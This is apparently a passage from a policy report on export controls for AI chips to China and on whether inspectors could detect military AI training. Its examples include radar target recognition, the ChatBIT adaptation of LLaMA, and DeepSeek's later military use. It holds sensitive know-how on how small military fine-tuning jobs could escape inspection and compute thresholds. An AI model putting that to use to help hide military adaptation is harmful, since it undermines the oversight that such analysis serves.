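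In the main stage of training one model, researchers hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and had the model predict features of the missing parts, which required no labels. They used labeled images only later, to teach the model to identify objects such as types of vehicle, so an inspector who watched only the main stage would have seen no military labels.

In the later stage, the labels would be the best technical evidence, because a city planner has little use for a model that tells one kind of tank from another. But a label is often a number, and if the firm hid the list of what the numbers mean, an expert would have to study the images. Even plainly military labels would not be conclusive, because academics test new methods on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, most of them Soviet-made and military.

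Good results on MSTAR do not show that a model would work in a war. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a model given only the ground around the vehicles identified 74.9% of them correctly, when guessing would have scored 10%. A model given only the vehicles scored 94.7% when the scenery was familiar from training, but 30.8% when it was new. An army would therefore probably need its own images of real targets in the places where it expected to fight. Finding such images at a firm would be much stronger evidence of military training than finding MSTAR.

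Officials could tell from the contract whether the training was military. The National University of Defense Technology is a military end user whatever it trains, so a contract naming it as the customer would be enough. If a mapping company ran the same program on the same public images to train a model to find buildings after a flood, the work would be civilian, even though the weights could be identical. The firm and its customer hold the contract and any private images, so American officials would have to get copies from the firm, the customer, an informant or an intelligence agency.

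### A vision model for farming or targeting

An object detector is a model that finds and labels things in a picture. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists three widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO, among those researchers have used to find military vehicles. A farmer could use the same detectors to count cattle in drone images.

Suppose a company trains a detector on drone pictures of cattle, tractors and crops for an agricultural cooperative. An inspector who opened every file would find only farm pictures, and everyone involved might be telling the truth. Somebody else could later train the detector further on a few thousand pictures of army trucks and put it in an attack drone.

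Only the model's later deployment could settle this case, and whoever flew the drones would have the evidence. If investigators recovered a drone, they could compare its model with the company's saved weights, because an adapted model often remains similar to the original. A match would suggest where the model came from, but not whether the company had knowingly supplied it.

The company's tests might give an earlier clue. A farming business has no obvious reason to measure how well its detector finds vehicles under camouflage nets, so an inspector should ask for the test images as well as the training data.

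### A language model that a military institute adapts

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model that answers questions on military subjects. The researchers made it by further training LLaMA-13B, a general language model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and the other four at universities.

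Meta's original training run was civilian and would have looked civilian to an inspector. The evidence of military purpose came later, from the researchers' employers, their stated aim of analyzing military intelligence, and the dialogue records. This evidence is public only because the researchers published a paper. If they had kept the project secret, only the institutes and universities would have had it.

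The ChatBIT paper is good evidence that military researchers adapted an American model, but not that PLA units use the adapted model. ChatBIT beat a similar model by about 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes other experiments. In one, researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Their method raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25% to 31%, but only in a simulation.

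Adaptation may nevertheless be the PLA's usual method. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA and China's defense industry are probably prioritizing models adapted for intelligence tasks, because general models have limitations in that work.

### Passing on a civilian model

A firm can train a model lawfully, and a military user can obtain it afterwards. In a January 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), used DeepSeek as an example. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. The documents behind the letter cover 2024, when there was no public sign that China's military was using DeepSeek's technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. Chinese military units later sought and used its models. Moolenaar concluded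 that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to distinguish commercial from military entities.

The PLA's use of openly published weights does not show that DeepSeek trained the models for military customers. According to Nvidia's records, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. An inspector who had watched all of it might have correctly reported a civilian run, and the PLA could still have used the model.

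Legal restrictions on the finished model have not solved this problem. Meta's license for Llama forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers adapted the model anyway. The January 2026 chip rule limits transfers of weights by buyers that rent out computing power, but IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* doubts that BIS could detect a transfer over a network inside China. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which Morrison Foerster notes BIS removed in November 2026, covered only unpublished weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's.

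### Adapting a model with little computing power

Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training it from the beginning. Suppose the average ChatBIT record was 500 tokens long and the researchers went through the data three times, for a total of 150 million tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the work would be:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One server with eight H200s at 40% utilization could do this in about an hour. Its aggregate TPP is about 127,000, or roughly 1% of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Meta trained the original model on about a trillion tokens, which took almost 7,000 times as much computing as estimated here for ChatBIT.

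A much lower threshold would be impractical. The example firm's 9,000 civilian chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations about every three seconds, so if the firm had to report every job of that size, the few military jobs would be hard to find among the ordinary ones.

Researchers can reduce the work further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as an important method for adapting Llama to military language with few resources. Image models can need even less computing power. Li and colleagues trained their radar model on eight Nvidia RTX 3090s, which are graphics cards made for video games.

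A small adaptation cannot turn a poor model into an excellent one, so a military user benefits most from starting with a strong general model. An inspector could notice the large training run that produces such a model, but that run may be entirely lawful. The military adaptation comes later and may be too small to notice, even if it is unlawful.

### Refusing all sales

McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, argues that the United States should export no AI chips to China. He points out that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a seller knowingly gave a false certification. He thinks the January rule would block most sales if officials applied it strictly and would not prevent military use if they applied it loosely.

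Moolenaar similarly wants Commerce to enforce the ban on military use even if that ends H200 sales to China. He said in November that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to China (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

A complete ban is also easier to verify than a conditional sale, and civilian firms' work for the PLA strengthens the case for a ban. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, almost three-quarters of the organizations that won multiple AI-related PLA contracts were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. If the PLA can use whatever those firms develop, limiting how many strong models they can train may be the only way to limit what the PLA receives.

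Nvidia has said it would be "nonsensical" for China's military to depend on American technology, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argues that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" will strengthen the American technology industry. Neither argument answers McGuire's point about proof, but proof would matter less if Nvidia were right.

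A ban also does little to prevent small adaptations, because the PLA could carry them out on smuggled or Chinese chips. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, criticized the January rule by citing a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026)). The network is a good reason to distrust buyers' promises, but it operated while the United States still refused such sales.

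### Selling under layered checks

Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined buyer could evade any single check, but argue that each one makes cheating more expensive and that the costs add up. For example, pings could monitor chips continuously, and an unusual result could lead to a video tour or a visit. They also suggest that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do, because a customer could split its work among several providers.

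If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But pings and serial-number checks cannot expose the example firm, because its chips never move. If those are two of the three checks and the third examines the firm's contracts, the combined chance is only 30%.

Layering is therefore effective against this kind of cheating only if several layers provide evidence of purpose. Inspectors could examine contracts, test images and procurement records. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which can verify many kinds of claims. An engineer may know who ordered a model even if the customer appears in no computer record. But Chinese employees might be unable to speak freely to American inspectors, and reporting a military contract to a foreign government could put them in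 serious danger.

Critics doubt that the companies would cooperate. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. IAPS adds that BIS cannot switch off an H200 after it is sold, and that a company with hundreds of thousands of chips may not care about losing the chance to buy more. BIS could keep some influence by approving small shipments and making each one depend on the buyer's record, but it would still need a way to detect violations.

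### Selling limited quantities or older chips

The Trump administration's January rule combines certifications with limits on the number and power of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Quantity is much easier to check than purpose, because BIS can count chips in export filings. A smaller supply also makes it harder for a firm to take on military work when it needs its chips for civilian customers.

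The limit is still high. CNAS estimated in January that it would allow China to buy the computing power of about 890,000 H200s, roughly twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. McGuire estimated about 1 million H200s. BIS later approved almost as many chips as CNAS had estimated, though far fewer arrived.

CNAS opposes the policy but acknowledges that the American lead would grow if US computing power kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed. That would reduce the harm from the sales without eliminating it. McGuire worries that exports would not stay fixed. He calculates that if officials applied the same 50% formula to the newer GB300, China could buy 2.5 million of them, increasing the computing power it installs in 2027 by more than 1,000%.

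Limits on quantity have little effect on small military projects. The example firm uses 1,000 chips for the institute, about 0.1% of 890,000. Older chips would mostly slow an adaptation, and a job that takes an hour on H200s would still be practical if it took a day.

### Renting instead of selling

A provider can cut off a customer who rents, which would be an advantage in Rhodium Group's scenario of renting through large American cloud companies. The November rule still allows licensed rentals, although Moolenaar welcomed it for closing what he considers a loophole.

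Cutting off access does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. To prevent downloads, the provider could keep the weights in its own data center and let the customer use the model only over the network. The provider could then withdraw access to the model as well as the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar combination of strong security for the weights and close monitoring of the data center.

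Chinese developers that publish their models could not accept this arrangement, and others might refuse to leave their most valuable product with an American company. Industry groups and foreign governments also object to giving the US government broad power over cloud services that operate in many countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### Separating military work

Governments could allow chip sales only to firms that keep military work in a separate company and building. The Validated End User program of 2007 came close to this by requiring participants to engage only in civilian activities. India made a similar split in its nuclear program after a 2005 agreement with the United States, dividing its facilities into civilian and military ones and opening the civilian ones to international inspection.

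Under such a rule, the example firm would have to move the institute's project to another company with its own chips. Inspectors at the original data center would no longer have to decide which jobs were civilian. Any military contract, data or customer they found there would be a violation.

Moolenaar's view of military-civil fusion implies that the separation between the civilian and military companies would exist only on paper. Separate companies can also conceal a shared purpose. CNAS cites research from late 2024 finding that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain almost 3 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Separate buildings also would not stop the civilian company from giving the military one a finished model.

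China could also object to a double standard. CNAS notes that xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have Pentagon contracts worth a total of $800 million, so American AI companies mix civilian and military work too.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that US policy in January sent "mixed signals" about its ultimate purpose. Strong enough checks might make sales acceptable to someone who mainly wants to keep chips from the PLA, but not to someone who wants to hold back China's whole AI industry.

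China's government has its own reasons to limit the trade. CNAS reported in January that customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary." Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip. Beijing later allowed some imports, which suggests that it wanted to control its dependence on American chips rather than end it at once.

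Nvidia's claim that China's military does not need its chips is also disputed. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham takes the military's continued interest in Nvidia chips as a sign that China lacks domestic alternatives for the most demanding work.

Several other factual questions separate the policies:

| Question | Competing answers | Evidence that would help |
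|---|---|---|
| Can the PLA get enough computing power without American chips? | Nvidia says yes. FDD sees signs that it cannot. | Records of which chips PLA units use, and for what |
| Does dangerous military work need many chips? | Limits on quantity help most if it does. Avellar and Grunewald think some of the most worrying uses do not. | Tests of small adapted models on military tasks |
| Would Chinese firms turn away or report military customers? | The January rule depends on their doing so. CNAS expects them to obey the Party instead. | Customer files, and cases in which a firm refused such work |
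| Would the risk of losing future sales deter a buyer? | It might if shipments were small. IAPS doubts it once a buyer has enough chips. | How buyers behave after BIS penalizes one of them |
| Would continued sales keep China dependent on American chips? | Jensen Huang argues that they would help. CNAS thinks Beijing wants to be able to stop imports once it no longer needs them. | Chinese firms' purchases as domestic chips improve |
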